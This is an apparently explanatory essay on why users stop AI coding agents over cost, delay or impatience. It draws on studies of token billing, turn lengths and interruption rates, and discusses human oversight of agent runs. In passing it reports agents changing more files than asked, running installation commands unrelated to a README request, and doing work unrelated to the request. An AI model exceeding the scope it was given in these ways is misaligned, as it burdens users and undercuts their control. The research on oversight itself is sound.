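# Cost, Waiting Time and Impatience as Reasons to Interrupt AI Agents

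## How an agent run uses money and time, and how it gets stopped

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools in a loop. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and chooses its next step. Many agents in daily use write software. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot take a request in plain language, such as "fix this failing test", and then work on their own for anywhere from a few seconds to several hours. Meanwhile, the user waits, watches or does something else.

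People sometimes stop an agent before it has finished because they have seen it make a mistake. They may also stop it when they have seen nothing wrong, because the work is slow, costs too much, uses up an allowance or seems to be making no progress. Those worries make more sense once one knows that the model rereads everything at every step.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, and other coding agents work in much the same way. The agent program builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model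 replies without requesting a tool.

Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first round, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second it reads the code and the test file, in the third it edits the code and runs the tests again, and in the fourth it reports success. By then the program has sent the model the output of the first test run three times.

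Bolin calls everything from the user's message to the agent's reply a turn. Anthropic's documentation uses the same word for a single pass through the loop, so the example has four turns by Anthropic's count and one turn of four rounds by Bolin's. Bolin's sense is more useful for studying interruptions, because the user hands over control at the start of such a turn and gets it back at the end. A run is an agent's full attempt at one task, and it can take several turns if the user adds instructions along the way.

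### Why the cost grows faster than the work

Providers count and bill what a model reads and writes in tokens, small units of text that are often shorter than a word. Suppose the first round of a run sends c tokens and each later round sends d more than the one before. Counting rounds from 0, round i sends c + i·d tokens, and N rounds together send

N·c + d·N(N − 1)/2

tokens, because the numbers from 0 to N − 1 add up to N(N − 1)/2. The first term grows in step with the number of rounds and the other with its square. With c = 20,000 and d = 2,000, a run of 40 rounds sends 2.36 million tokens. A run of 80 rounds sends 7.92 million, which is more than three times as many for twice the rounds.

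The value of d is realistic. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, analysed logs of 43 developers' daily work with Claude Code and Codex. In rounds where the history grew, the average increase was about 1,700 tokens in Claude Code and 1,800 in Codex. The value of c is low for a turn late in a conversation, since each new turn inherits the history of the earlier ones.

A prompt cache makes this affordable by storing the results of text the model has already read, so the provider doesn't have to compute them again. It works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. An agent loop normally meets this condition because it only adds text to the end. Bolin points out that the data sent still grows with the square of the number of rounds, while the model's computation grows only linearly when the cache is hit. The customer's bill is somewhere between the two, because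 providers charge a reduced price for each stored token the model rereads.

The price list that Zhu and colleagues used shows how far the reduction goes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 it gives $5 per million fresh input tokens and 50 cents per million cached ones. Without a cache, the input for the 40-round run above would cost $11.80 and for the 80-round run $39.60. With a perfect cache, which charges the full price only the first time the model reads a token, the figures drop to about $1.62 and $4.76. So the cache removes nearly nine-tenths of the bill, and doubling the rounds still almost triples what is left. The price of one more round climbs too, from about 2 cents in the second round to about 10 cents in the eightieth. (The model's own output comes on top.)

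Real bills follow the same pattern. In the developers' logs, rereading cached text accounted for 59.5 per cent of the estimated spending, even though a cached token cost about a tenth as much as a fresh one. The models' output accounted for 11.2 per cent.

This growth is limited because a model can take in only so much text at once. When the history nears that limit, or some lower threshold, the program compacts it by having the model write a summary that replaces most of the history. Growth then resumes from a lower point.

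### How long a turn takes

The largest dataset on real turns comes from Microsoft. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, examines a sample of GitHub Copilot's records from the first week of June 2026. The sample covers 3.2 million users in the United States, 13.5 million sessions (a session is one continuing conversation) and 95.1 million turns. The records include times, token counts and whether each tool call succeeded, but no prompts, code or answers.

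| Per turn | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (seconds) | 63.4 | 163.0 | 392.1 | 396.3 |
| Prompt tokens | 227,600 | 654,000 | 1.50 million | 582,500 |
| Calls to the model | 4.5 | 7.9 | 15.9 | 6.6 |

No single turn can contain 7.9 calls, so Liu and colleagues probably averaged the turns within each session before taking percentiles. Their running text gives lower medians, 3 calls and 160,200 prompt tokens, which may be the figures for individual turns. By either set of figures, a typical turn takes about a minute and sends the model a couple of hundred thousand tokens, nearly all from the cache.

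The mean duration of a turn is 396 seconds, which is six times the median and above the 90th percentile, so more than nine turns in ten are shorter than the mean. Even if every turn below the 90th percentile lasted as long as the table allows, those turns would contribute only about 131 seconds to the mean. The longest tenth must contribute the other 265, so those turns last at least 44 minutes on average and take up at least two-thirds of all the time that agents spend working. A user who has just sent a request can expect to wait 6.6 minutes on average, and most likely much less, but one who has already waited six and a half minutes faces at least another 37 on average.

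A long wait is therefore evidence that the turn belongs to the slow minority, so each minute of waiting doesn't necessarily bring the expected end a minute nearer. The exact figure of 37 minutes is less reliable than the direction of the effect. If the table rests on session averages, it describes single turns only loosely, and a few commands that hung overnight could raise the mean considerably. But Zhu and colleagues, who timed individual requests, found a similar skew in their much smaller group, with a median of 38 seconds, a 90th percentile of 6.4 minutes and a mean of 4.3 minutes. Costs were just as uneven. The median request cost 33 cents and the mean was $1.01, while one in a hundred cost more than $9.

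We only partly know what happens in the long turns. Liu and colleagues sorted turns by their pattern of activity and found one group, 9.1 per cent of the total, in which tools failed repeatedly and the agent kept retrying. A typical turn in this group made 36 calls to the model. Slow commands also lengthen turns. Half of all tool calls finish within 166 milliseconds, but builds take 78 seconds on average because a few run for so long. Compaction adds another pause, which at the median takes up about 22 per cent of the turn in which it occurs. A user may find it hard to tell these delays from each other or from useful work on a difficult problem. Liu and colleagues did not have the content of the turns, so they could not tell which ones had achieved what the user wanted.

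### What the user sees meanwhile

While Claude Code works, it shows a moving indicator and a count of the turn's tokens. Users can add a status bar to see the session's estimated cost, the elapsed time and, for subscribers, the share of the five-hour and weekly allowances already used. A separate usage screen gives more detail. The sample screen in Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* shows an estimated cost of $0.55, 6 minutes and 20 seconds of waiting for the model, and more than six and a half hours since the session began. A user who mistook the session's length for the time spent waiting would think the agent was much slower than it was.

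The dollar figure can also mislead. Claude Code calculates it on the user's machine from token counts and, normally, list prices, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't apply to the bills of people who pay a flat monthly subscription. A subscriber who stops a run because the counter has reached $5 would not have been charged that amount anyway, although the run does use up part of their allowance.

Copilot shows similar information in several places. Its command-line version has a live timer for each tool call, meant to help users spot slow commands (GitHub, 2026). In the code editor VS Code, it breaks down usage by model for every turn, a feature announced in late August (GitHub, 2026). VS Code also has a dashboard that shows the percentage of the month's credits already used, according to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot frequently asked questions*. In Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger programming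 environment, GitHub (2026) added alerts for users who are approaching their limit, at a threshold they can adjust.

Codex users can type a command to check their token use and remaining limits. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that the agent itself cannot look up these figures, so it cannot choose a method that uses fewer tokens or finish early as a limit approaches. The user therefore has to monitor the agent's usage.

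All these displays show how much a run has used or how much of its allowance is left, but not how much of the task remains.

### Four endings that look alike

Apart from finishing normally or crashing, a run can end in four ways that data on agents often mix up.

A user can interrupt an agent by halting it in the middle of a turn, which in Claude Code means pressing the Escape key. Typing a message does not interrupt the agent. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* explains that Claude Code queues a message that arrives mid-turn and passes it to the model once the current tool calls finish. A user can therefore correct an agent without interrupting it, so a count of interruptions will miss many corrections. Microsoft's *Build with AI in VS Code* warns that stopping an agent does not undo the actions it has completed, so any files it has changed stay changed.

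An agent run may end because it reaches a limit. Providers set usage limits, which restrict use within a period such as five hours or a week, while users or their organisations set budget caps on money, tokens, time or steps. Anthropic's toolkit for developers returns different result codes for reaching the dollar cap, reaching the cap on rounds, and crashing, so an analyst can separate them. (Spending can slightly overshoot the dollar cap because the price of a response is known only after it arrives.) Sometimes a cap and a personal decision are harder to separate. With the session limits in GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026), an interactive run that reaches its limit pauses and prompts the user to raise it, then continues from the same point if the user does. If the user declines, the cap has stopped the run and the user has decided that it should stay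 stopped.

The user may also walk away. This leaves almost no trace, since the agent completes its turn and the log shows an ordinary finish followed by silence. A long silence is weak evidence by itself that the user got tired of waiting and left for good, because they may have been at lunch or reading the new code carefully. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, waiting for the human made up 92.3 per cent of the total time across all sessions, mainly because a minority of sessions stayed open for hours or days. The median session held a single request and no wait for the human, but one session in a hundred lasted more than 206 hours.

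Lastly, the agent may stop to ask the user a question. According to Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, a turn ends when Claude judges the task complete or needs more context. Codex can also end a turn with a question, which looks the same as a finished job in a simple log. Claude Code can also ask the user questions through a special tool. The question then appears in the log as a tool call that took several minutes, inside a turn that seems to be still running. An analyst who missed this would count the time the user took to answer as time the agent spent working.

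### Economic stops

An economic stop is an interruption that a user makes because of money, quota or time, rather than an error the user has seen. Only the first of the four endings can be an economic stop. Identifying one requires knowing the user's motive, which a key press does not show. Liu and colleagues had a record of whether the user had cancelled each turn and used it in a model that predicts how long a session will stay idle, but they did not publish the share of turns cancelled or any reasons for the cancellations. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of users' messages from the logs they released to protect privacy, including any complaints about slowness or price.

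Even complete transcripts would not always show why a user stopped an agent, because some people press Escape and type nothing, and others give a new instruction that would fit either motive. Motives can also mix, especially when an agent is dithering, which means repeatedly reading or editing the same file without visible progress. A user who stops it on the fourth reading, as the cost counter rises, may have decided that the agent is stuck or that it is too expensive, and may not know which thought came first.

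The way users are billed can rule out some motives for stopping an agent. In 2025 GitHub charged for each prompt in Copilot's agent mode and nothing for the work that followed, so a user who stopped the agent midway might have been impatient but was unlikely to be trying to save money. Under metered billing, where customers pay by the amount used, every further round costs money, so users might stop an agent for either reason. To tell the two motives apart, researchers have to ask users why they stopped, interpret what they type afterwards, or change the price or the waiting time and see whether the number of stops changes.

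## Three views of stopping an agent over cost or delay

Stopping an agent over cost or delay can be seen as useful oversight, an ordinary spending decision, or a mistake. Few people have argued about these stops directly. Most of the arguments come from work on related problems, such as programs that automatically halt failing runs, surprise cloud computing bills, and how closely people should supervise agents.

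### Stops as oversight

The case for oversight begins with the fact that agents' work is hard to follow. Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026). Ten often watched the agent work to catch errors, and one had stopped it after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the agent's running record of its reasoning illegible, and one without a technical background had fallen back on trusting it. Such a user can still check the elapsed time and token count. If bad runs take longer and cost more than good ones, the user can use these measures to spot trouble without understanding the work.

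There is some evidence that failed runs take longer. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built a program that stops coding agents early, drawing on earlier findings that failed runs tend to be longer and to contain repetition and loops. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt the same 500 programming problems four times each. When they ranked a model's four runs on a problem by cost, the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. Repeated viewing and editing of the same files rose sharply in the expensive runs. The models also generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The gap was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues think the likely reason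 is that models can't reliably detect when they are unable to solve a task, in which case somebody else has to decide when to stop them.

The argument about people comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one than new users do, but they interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic thinks they stop checking every action in advance and instead step in when something looks wrong, and it takes the higher interruption rate as a sign of "active monitoring". It also offers explanations that don't depend on better monitoring: experienced users may set harder tasks that need more input, and the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The argument also covers interruptions of every kind, and slowness and excess are only one group of reasons in Anthropic's data. Users could therefore be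 getting better at monitoring while still stopping agents over cost or delay out of impatience.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about when they intervene and when they would like an agent to pause and check in. Of those who intervened over excess time or budget, 63 per cent wanted a check-in when time or token use exceeded expectations, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Wu and colleagues conclude that developers want pauses at the points where they have seen agents go wrong, which would make an overrun one way of going wrong. But developers who were only concerned about their budget would give the same answers.

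A run may also be long only because the task is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same agent attempted two tasks from the web framework Django ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Given one failed and one successful run from the 20, a predictor that uses only each task's failure rate picks out the failed run 90 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. When both runs are of the same task, it does no better than chance. Similarly, a user who looks only at elapsed time may be able to tell that the task is hard but not that this attempt is going badly.

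Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, argue that a hard task calls for stopping or getting human help, a weak model calls for switching to a stronger one, and an unlucky attempt calls for trying again. So a user who stops a slow run on a hard task may well be right to stop it, but wrong to restart the same agent hoping for better luck.

### Stops as spending decisions

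A user doesn't have to believe that a run is failing to decide against paying for the rest of it. Suppose the finished result is worth V to the user, the run has a probability p of producing it, and finishing will cost a further c in money and in the user's time. If stopping yields nothing, continuing is worthwhile only when

p·V > c.

Money already spent is irrelevant to the decision to stop. Even if success is certain, a user who values the result at $5 should stop a run that needs another $8. V is often low because the user can do the work by hand. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59 per cent of developers said they worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and a user may realise only halfway through a run that the task is one of these. The estimate of c can also rise when nothing has gone wrong, since a turn that has already lasted a long time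 will probably last much longer.

Ideally the user would settle all this before starting. Bai and colleagues report two common complaints about the pricing of coding agents, which they credit to a 2024 publication by Kinde: users don't learn the final cost until the task is finished, and they pay even if it fails. Judging by the paper's own measurements, the first complaint would be hard to fix. Token use differed by up to 30 times between runs of the same task. Models' forecasts of their own use correlated only weakly or moderately with the real figures (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low. Experts' judgements of difficulty helped little. Of the tasks they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A customer who can't see the price in advance has to decide whether to accept it while the agent is running, and can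 then refuse only by stopping the agent.

In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) argues that providers should, by default, cut customers off automatically when their spending reaches a set monthly amount. Customers could opt out by ticking a box accepting responsibility for later charges. He says coding agents have made it very easy to set up things that cost money, such as hosted applications and calls to paid services. A warning email isn't enough, he argues, because it may arrive at midnight and the service may spend thousands of dollars more before anyone wakes up. Although businesses don't want their applications to return errors when a budget runs out, Willison expects most to prefer that to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. He notes that Amazon's and Google's cloud services have both begun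 to introduce spending limits.

Willison's argument is about services on which agents run up bills and doesn't discuss halting an agent in the middle of a turn, but the principle carries over. The proposal openly accepts that a hard cap would shut down an application that is working properly. It also gives some support to the view that stops are a form of oversight, since the "rogue service" that spends all night is malfunctioning, and the bill may be the first sign of the problem.

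Delay can matter as well as money. Reece (2026) distinguishes between iterating quickly through small changes and leaving an agent to work on a hard problem for minutes or hours. For quick iteration, speed matters more than almost anything else, so a correct answer that takes ten minutes may be useless. The people Pu and colleagues interviewed felt that they wasted time if they stayed to watch and lost their concentration if they switched to something else.

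Sometimes there is little to gain from letting a run continue. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines coding agents that keep testing, revising and tidying after their own tests have passed. This extra work may fix a remaining fault or introduce a new one, so stopping early sometimes means missing a fix. When a run has gone well, it is reasonable to ask whether the chance of another fix is worth the money.

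A weakness of this view is that people may not judge price separately from quality. Three-quarters of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues agreed that agents justified their monetary cost. But for 11 of 12 agent problems, such as plausible but incorrect output, agreement was lower among developers who encountered the problem more often. A user who says "this is costing too much" may mean that p has fallen.

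### Stops as mistakes

A spending limit can stop a run that would eventually have passed. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) make this argument against budget caps in *StopLoss*, and they trained their stopping program to count an expensive run as a success if it eventually passes. An impatient user can easily make the same mistake. In *What Changed Since May*, the developer Peter Steinberger reports that Codex sometimes reads files silently for 10 or 15 minutes before it writes any code. He finds this annoying but still trusts Codex with a rewrite lasting several hours. A user who watched for only five minutes might reasonably conclude that Codex was dithering and stop it before it wrote anything.

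Anthropic makes a broader claim, that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that existing models already had capacity to spare. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns that this measures task difficulty and can't be compared directly with running time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also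 argue that models can do more than people ask of them.

This evidence falls well short of showing that users stop good runs, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do. The spare capacity might be in tasks that nobody gives the agent. Interventions may have fallen because the model improved and needed less correction. Anthropic also sells the tokens that longer runs consume. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* makes the commercial case for fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who let the agent proceed without manual approval ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to code). But those customers may already have been more productive, and the interruptions that auto mode removes are the agent's requests for permission, not users' decisions to stop it.

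Research on automatic stopping is more directly relevant. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can judge their own budgets, distinguishes the false abort, which stops a run that would have succeeded, from the false continue, which wastes computing on a run that will fail. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) calls the false abort "the critical error mode" and warns that the risk builds up over repeated checks. If each of ten independent checks wrongly stopped 5 per cent of the good runs that reached it, together they would stop about 40 per cent of all good runs. A user who glances at the cost counter every minute faces a milder form of this problem, because someone who tolerates a run at one glance will probably tolerate it at the next. Even a stopped run that was going to fail may have been worth something. Wang and colleagues point to an analysis in which more than half of failing runs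 stayed close to a known good way of solving the problem.

Nor does good judgement about failure guarantee a good result. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a program that was very good at telling failing runs from successful ones, and found that acting on its warnings cut one model's success rate by about 26 percentage points. Let p now stand for the share of runs that fail if left alone, r for the share of those that intervention rescues, and d for the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Intervention then changes the success rate by

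p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12 per cent and d about 56 per cent, so intervening could help only if more than 82 per cent of runs were failing anyway. (They were, at 89 per cent.)

Vasudev and colleagues studied two mild interventions, undoing the agent's last action and adding a warning. A plain stop does worse under the same formula because a run that has ended can't recover. This makes r zero, so the success rate can only fall or stay the same. Any benefit from stopping must come from the money and time it saves, or from what the user does next.

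### Where the views part

Much of the conflict between these views comes from two meanings of "mistake". Stopping a run that would have succeeded may still be sensible if the result would have cost more than it was worth. A user can also regret stopping a run that was failing if a short correction would have fixed it. The oversight and spending views are also compatible, since someone who takes a high bill as a sign of trouble can lower their estimate of success and then ask whether the rest is still worth paying for.

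The same study can therefore support more than one view. Wang and colleagues observe that failed runs are longer, but they also warn about false alarms. Bai and colleagues document looping in expensive runs, but their findings also give customers a reason to abandon sound ones. Anthropic's study is the most awkward case, because Anthropic interprets more interruptions by experienced users as good monitoring and fewer interventions by its own staff as progress. Both interpretations may be right, since one compares users with different amounts of experience and the other follows a single company over several months. But a rise or fall in interruptions can't by itself show whether oversight has improved.

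The three views disagree on four questions that evidence could settle. One is whether users stop agents over cost or delay when the agent has made no error. If these stops are spending decisions, they should occur in runs where nothing is wrong, whereas stops that are useful oversight would mostly follow a fault, even if the user hasn't identified it.

The three views also differ on how prices, limits and clocks should affect stops. If stopping is a spending decision, users should respond to a higher price even when the agent works exactly as before. If users treat cost as a symptom of a problem, the price itself should matter less than whether the run looks unusual. If a clock led to more stops with no change in price or speed, that would suggest impatience, although the clock might also help people notice a command that had hung.

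Users' stops count as informed oversight only if they fall on failing runs more often than random stops would. If 30 per cent of all runs fail, a user who stopped runs at random would stop a failing one 30 per cent of the time. Users could do much better than that and still end many runs that would have succeeded.

Liang and colleagues state that automatic stopping lowers the cost per solved task only if the work it avoids costs more than the monitoring and the lost successes combined. When a person does the stopping, monitoring takes their attention, and the comparison must also include whatever it takes to finish the job afterward.

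## How many interruptions come from slowness or expense, and whether errors explain them

The best figures on why people interrupt agents come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions, had Claude infer a reason for each from the surrounding session, and grouped similar reasons. In 32 per cent of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the user stopped Claude because it was "slow, hanging, or excessive".

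Anthropic also found that new users, with around 10 sessions behind them, interrupted in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. Multiplying these rates by each reason's share of interruptions gives a rough estimate of how often people interrupt for that reason.

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions | Per 1,000 turns, new users | Per 1,000 turns, experienced users |
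|---|---|---|---|
| Missing technical context or corrections | 32% | 16 | 29 |
| Claude slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | 8.5 | 15 |
| Enough help to proceed alone | 7% | 3.5 | 6 |
| User wants to take the next step | 7% | 3.5 | 6 |
| Requirements changed mid-task | 5% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Not listed | 32% | 16 | 29 |

Users stop Claude for being slow, hanging or excessive in roughly 0.9 to 1.5 per cent of turns. At those rates, a developer who sends 50 requests a day would stop it for these reasons about two to four times in a five-day week.

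This assumes that the 17 per cent applies equally to new and experienced users, but Anthropic doesn't report reasons by experience. Beginners might well differ, since they know less about how long a task should take. If slowness and excess made up 25 per cent of their interruptions, the low end would rise from 0.9 to 1.25 per cent of turns. The rates and the reasons may also describe different people, because the rates cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic doesn't mention that restriction for the sample of reasons. The data therefore support only a rough estimate of about one turn in a hundred.

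### What the 17 per cent contains

A user who finds Claude slow is complaining about delay, but one who notices a hanging run has arguably seen an error, because a command that never returns is a technical fault. "Excessive" could mean too many minutes, too many tokens, too long an explanation or too many changed files. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51 per cent of developers said they intervened because an agent changed more than they had asked. Claude could have filed a stop like that under "excessive" or under corrections. Anthropic combined some closely related groups by hand and edited their names, so the label may cover complaints from originally separate groups.

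Economic stops could therefore be well below 17 per cent of interruptions. They could also be above it. None of the five listed reasons mentions money or usage limits, and together the five account for only 68 per cent of interruptions, so stops over cost may be somewhere in the other 32 per cent. They probably don't form one large group there. Anthropic lists the reasons in descending order and calls them common, so a group for cost would most likely have made the list if it had exceeded 5 per cent. Several smaller groups could still add up to more than that. (Anthropic's matching list of why Claude stops itself covers 92 per cent of cases with five entries, so either people's motives are more varied or they are harder to read from a transcript.)

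It's less clear how to count users who stopped the agent because they had enough help to carry on alone, or because they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. Neither group was reacting to an error. The rest of the run had become worth less to them than the money and time it would take, so stopping was an economic decision in a broad sense. But users who see no value in the remaining work will stop it at any price or speed, so these stops are economic in the narrower sense only if the user would have let a cheaper or faster agent finish. Counting both groups in full would bring the total to 31 per cent of interruptions, or 1.6 to 2.8 per cent of turns, almost level with context and corrections.

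### Reading motives from a transcript

These figures depend on Claude's ability to tell why somebody pressed Escape. Anthropic's later paper, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), describes a tool that has Claude answer a researcher's question about each conversation in a sample and then groups the answers. The February study describes the same kind of procedure. The later paper cautions that the results are sensitive to the wording of the question, and that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

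Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question demands an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when the conversation contains almost no evidence. In a made-up example, a researcher asks about each user's attitude to running. Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that a user prefers sitting still and therefore dislikes running. Asking why each user interrupted could cause the same problem, because many users press Escape without typing anything that explains why.

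Grouping the answers adds more noise. Two passes over the same data produce different groups, and one topic may spread across several of them. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and an explicit option such as "nothing notable" for any question that would otherwise force an answer. When Anthropic checked by hand whether the tool had grouped conversations correctly by topic, only about 3 per cent were in a group that didn't clearly describe them. It did not validate judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and the claim that a user lost patience because Claude was slow involves some of each.

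The resulting errors could make slowness seem either less or more common than it is. Suppose a user waits six minutes, presses Escape and types "just use the existing helper function". Claude would probably record a correction, although the user might never have looked closely if the agent had finished in one minute. Another user might stop a long run because a colleague has just fixed the bug, and close the laptop without typing anything. Claude would see only a long transcript that breaks off, and could easily guess that the user stopped because the agent was slow.

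Asking people avoids this guesswork, though it depends on their memory. Wu and colleagues gave developers a list of possible reasons for intervening. The top three were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent), or had changed more than requested. "Excess time or budget" was a separate option and ranked below all three. Of the developers who chose it, 63 per cent also wanted a check-in when time or token use runs over, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The correlation between the two answers was 0.375. Together, these figures imply that either about 19 per cent or about 75 per cent of developers chose the option, and its rank rules out the higher figure.

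About one developer in five gave excess time or budget as a reason for intervening. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, which is a share of interruptions rather than people, and "intervening" can include corrections that don't halt the agent. It still gives some support to the idea that slowness and expense are real reasons to intervene, though much less common ones than mistakes. Developers could choose several reasons, so someone who picked this one may have been thinking of a run that was over budget because it was going wrong.

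### Interruptions in public logs

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's data, but they can inspect the logs in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which come from open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions with coding agents. The second version of the dataset, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from 589 users. About 69 per cent of the data comes from Claude Code.

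Users in these logs interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns. The rate was stable from January to September and ranged only from 3.5 to 5.2 per cent depending on how much of the final code the agent had written. The overall rate is slightly below Anthropic's figure for new users, which is a little surprising because the users in these logs were keen enough to install a logging tool for their agents. Their turns were also shorter, with a median of about 20 seconds compared with 45 in Anthropic's study, which left less time to interrupt.

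Baumann and colleagues don't sort interruptions by motive. They had a model classify users' messages as corrections, rejections, failure reports or none of these, but excluded interruptions. Some motives are still clear from the transcript. In one example they print, a user asked the agent to update a README file, and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word.

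The timing of interruptions offers another clue. In 14.7 per cent of interrupted turns, the last thing the agent did was to leave planning mode, a step that makes up only 0.1 per cent of all tool calls. The agent had just finished its plan and hadn't yet changed any code. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent at this point, which seems right, since they have just read what it intends to do. Some of these may simply be refusals to approve the plan. Either way, about one interruption in seven falls at a natural moment for review, where impatience is a less obvious explanation. (A user could still reject a plan because it looks expensive.)

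An interrupted session in the logs may have a low success score because the user stopped it early, so the score alone doesn't show that the run was already failing. Baumann and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5 per cent scored 50 or more. They then read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions, which ranged from 2 to 15. The most common failures were work unrelated to the request and interruptions that ended the session before the agent had delivered anything meaningful.

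The interruption itself lowers the score that the rating model gives a session. The model's instructions count an abrupt stop, such as a user abandoning a task midway, as a negative sign, and they include the phrase "weigh the ending heavily". If a user halts a sound run for reasons unrelated to the agent's work, the session still gets a low rating, which makes the run look as if it was failing. A fair test would show the model the transcript only up to the moment before the interruption, without revealing that one followed. Better still, researchers could restart the agent from that point and see whether it succeeds.

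Starting from the worst sessions also leaves out the interruptions that did no harm. The dataset averages about 13 prompts per session, so a rate of 4.5 per cent means more than one interruption for every two sessions. Only an eighth of sessions scored below 50, so unless the interruptions are heavily concentrated there, most happened in sessions that the model rated as at least moderately successful.

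Some sessions that users abandoned are missing from the dataset. The logging tool links each session to a commit, which saves changes to a project's history, so a session is not included if the user discards everything the agent did. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 10 per cent of the true total and each scored zero, the mean rating would fall from 73.2 to 65.9. If they made up 30 per cent, it would fall to 51.2.

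The interruption rate, by contrast, would rise. Suppose the missing sessions are 10 per cent of the total, are as long as the others, and each end with one extra interruption. The overall rate would then be about 5.3 per cent of turns instead of 4.5. That correction is modest for interruptions in general, but it could be large for economic stops. A user who decides a task isn't worth the money has little reason to keep what the agent has done so far, so these stops may be among the most likely to be missing from the data.

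### What developers did under observation

Watching developers work lets a researcher see what is on the screen when they stop an agent and hear what they say about it. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers think aloud as they used the agent in the code editor Cursor to work on 33 open issues, mostly bugs and feature requests, in projects they already knew. The developers followed the agent's work live for 84 per cent of their 269 prompts. They stopped it early in 11 per cent of prompts, or about 30 times.

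Participants halted 39 per cent of the responses in which the agent took more than three actions, such as running a command or changing code, and 9 per cent of the others. If the overall rate was 11 per cent, there were only about 20 of these longer responses, so the 39 per cent is imprecise. Responses with more actions usually take longer, so impatience would produce the same pattern. But Kumar and colleagues connect it with participants' fear of losing control. One participant said they weren't comfortable when the agent made edits they couldn't track, and another complained that it "took over" and left a mess.

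Participants also seem to have worried about terminal commands, which can permanently alter or delete files. Kumar and colleagues say that participants were nearly three times as likely to stop a response that included such commands (61 versus 21 per cent). Those figures can't both be rates of stopping if participants stopped only 11 per cent of responses overall. They may be the shares of stopped and unstopped responses that contained commands, which would still suggest that participants were reacting to what the agent was doing and not just to how long it took.

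In the two most useful cases, nobody pressed stop. One participant noticed that a set of tests was taking a long time and knew from experience with the project that this meant they were failing. Instead of interrupting, the participant worked on the problem by hand while the agent discovered the failure. Another saw the agent going down a wrong path but let it finish, afraid that interfering would break something. The slowness in the first case was a symptom of an error, as the oversight view would predict, but neither that slowness nor the error plainly seen in the second case led the user to stop the agent.

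Kumar and colleagues describe no stops caused by slowness or cost. Cost was unlikely to matter in their study, though, because almost everyone worked by remote control on the researchers' computer, so participants presumably paid nothing for tokens, and the researchers told them to use the agent for everything they could. Cursor's agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at the time, and most participants had never used an agent like it.

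### A test for independence

Counting the reasons users give can't settle whether errors explain these stops, even if every reason is accurate. A user may say "too slow" about a run that was slow because it was failing. To settle the question, we would need to know whether that user would have stopped the run at the same point if it had been cheaper or faster.

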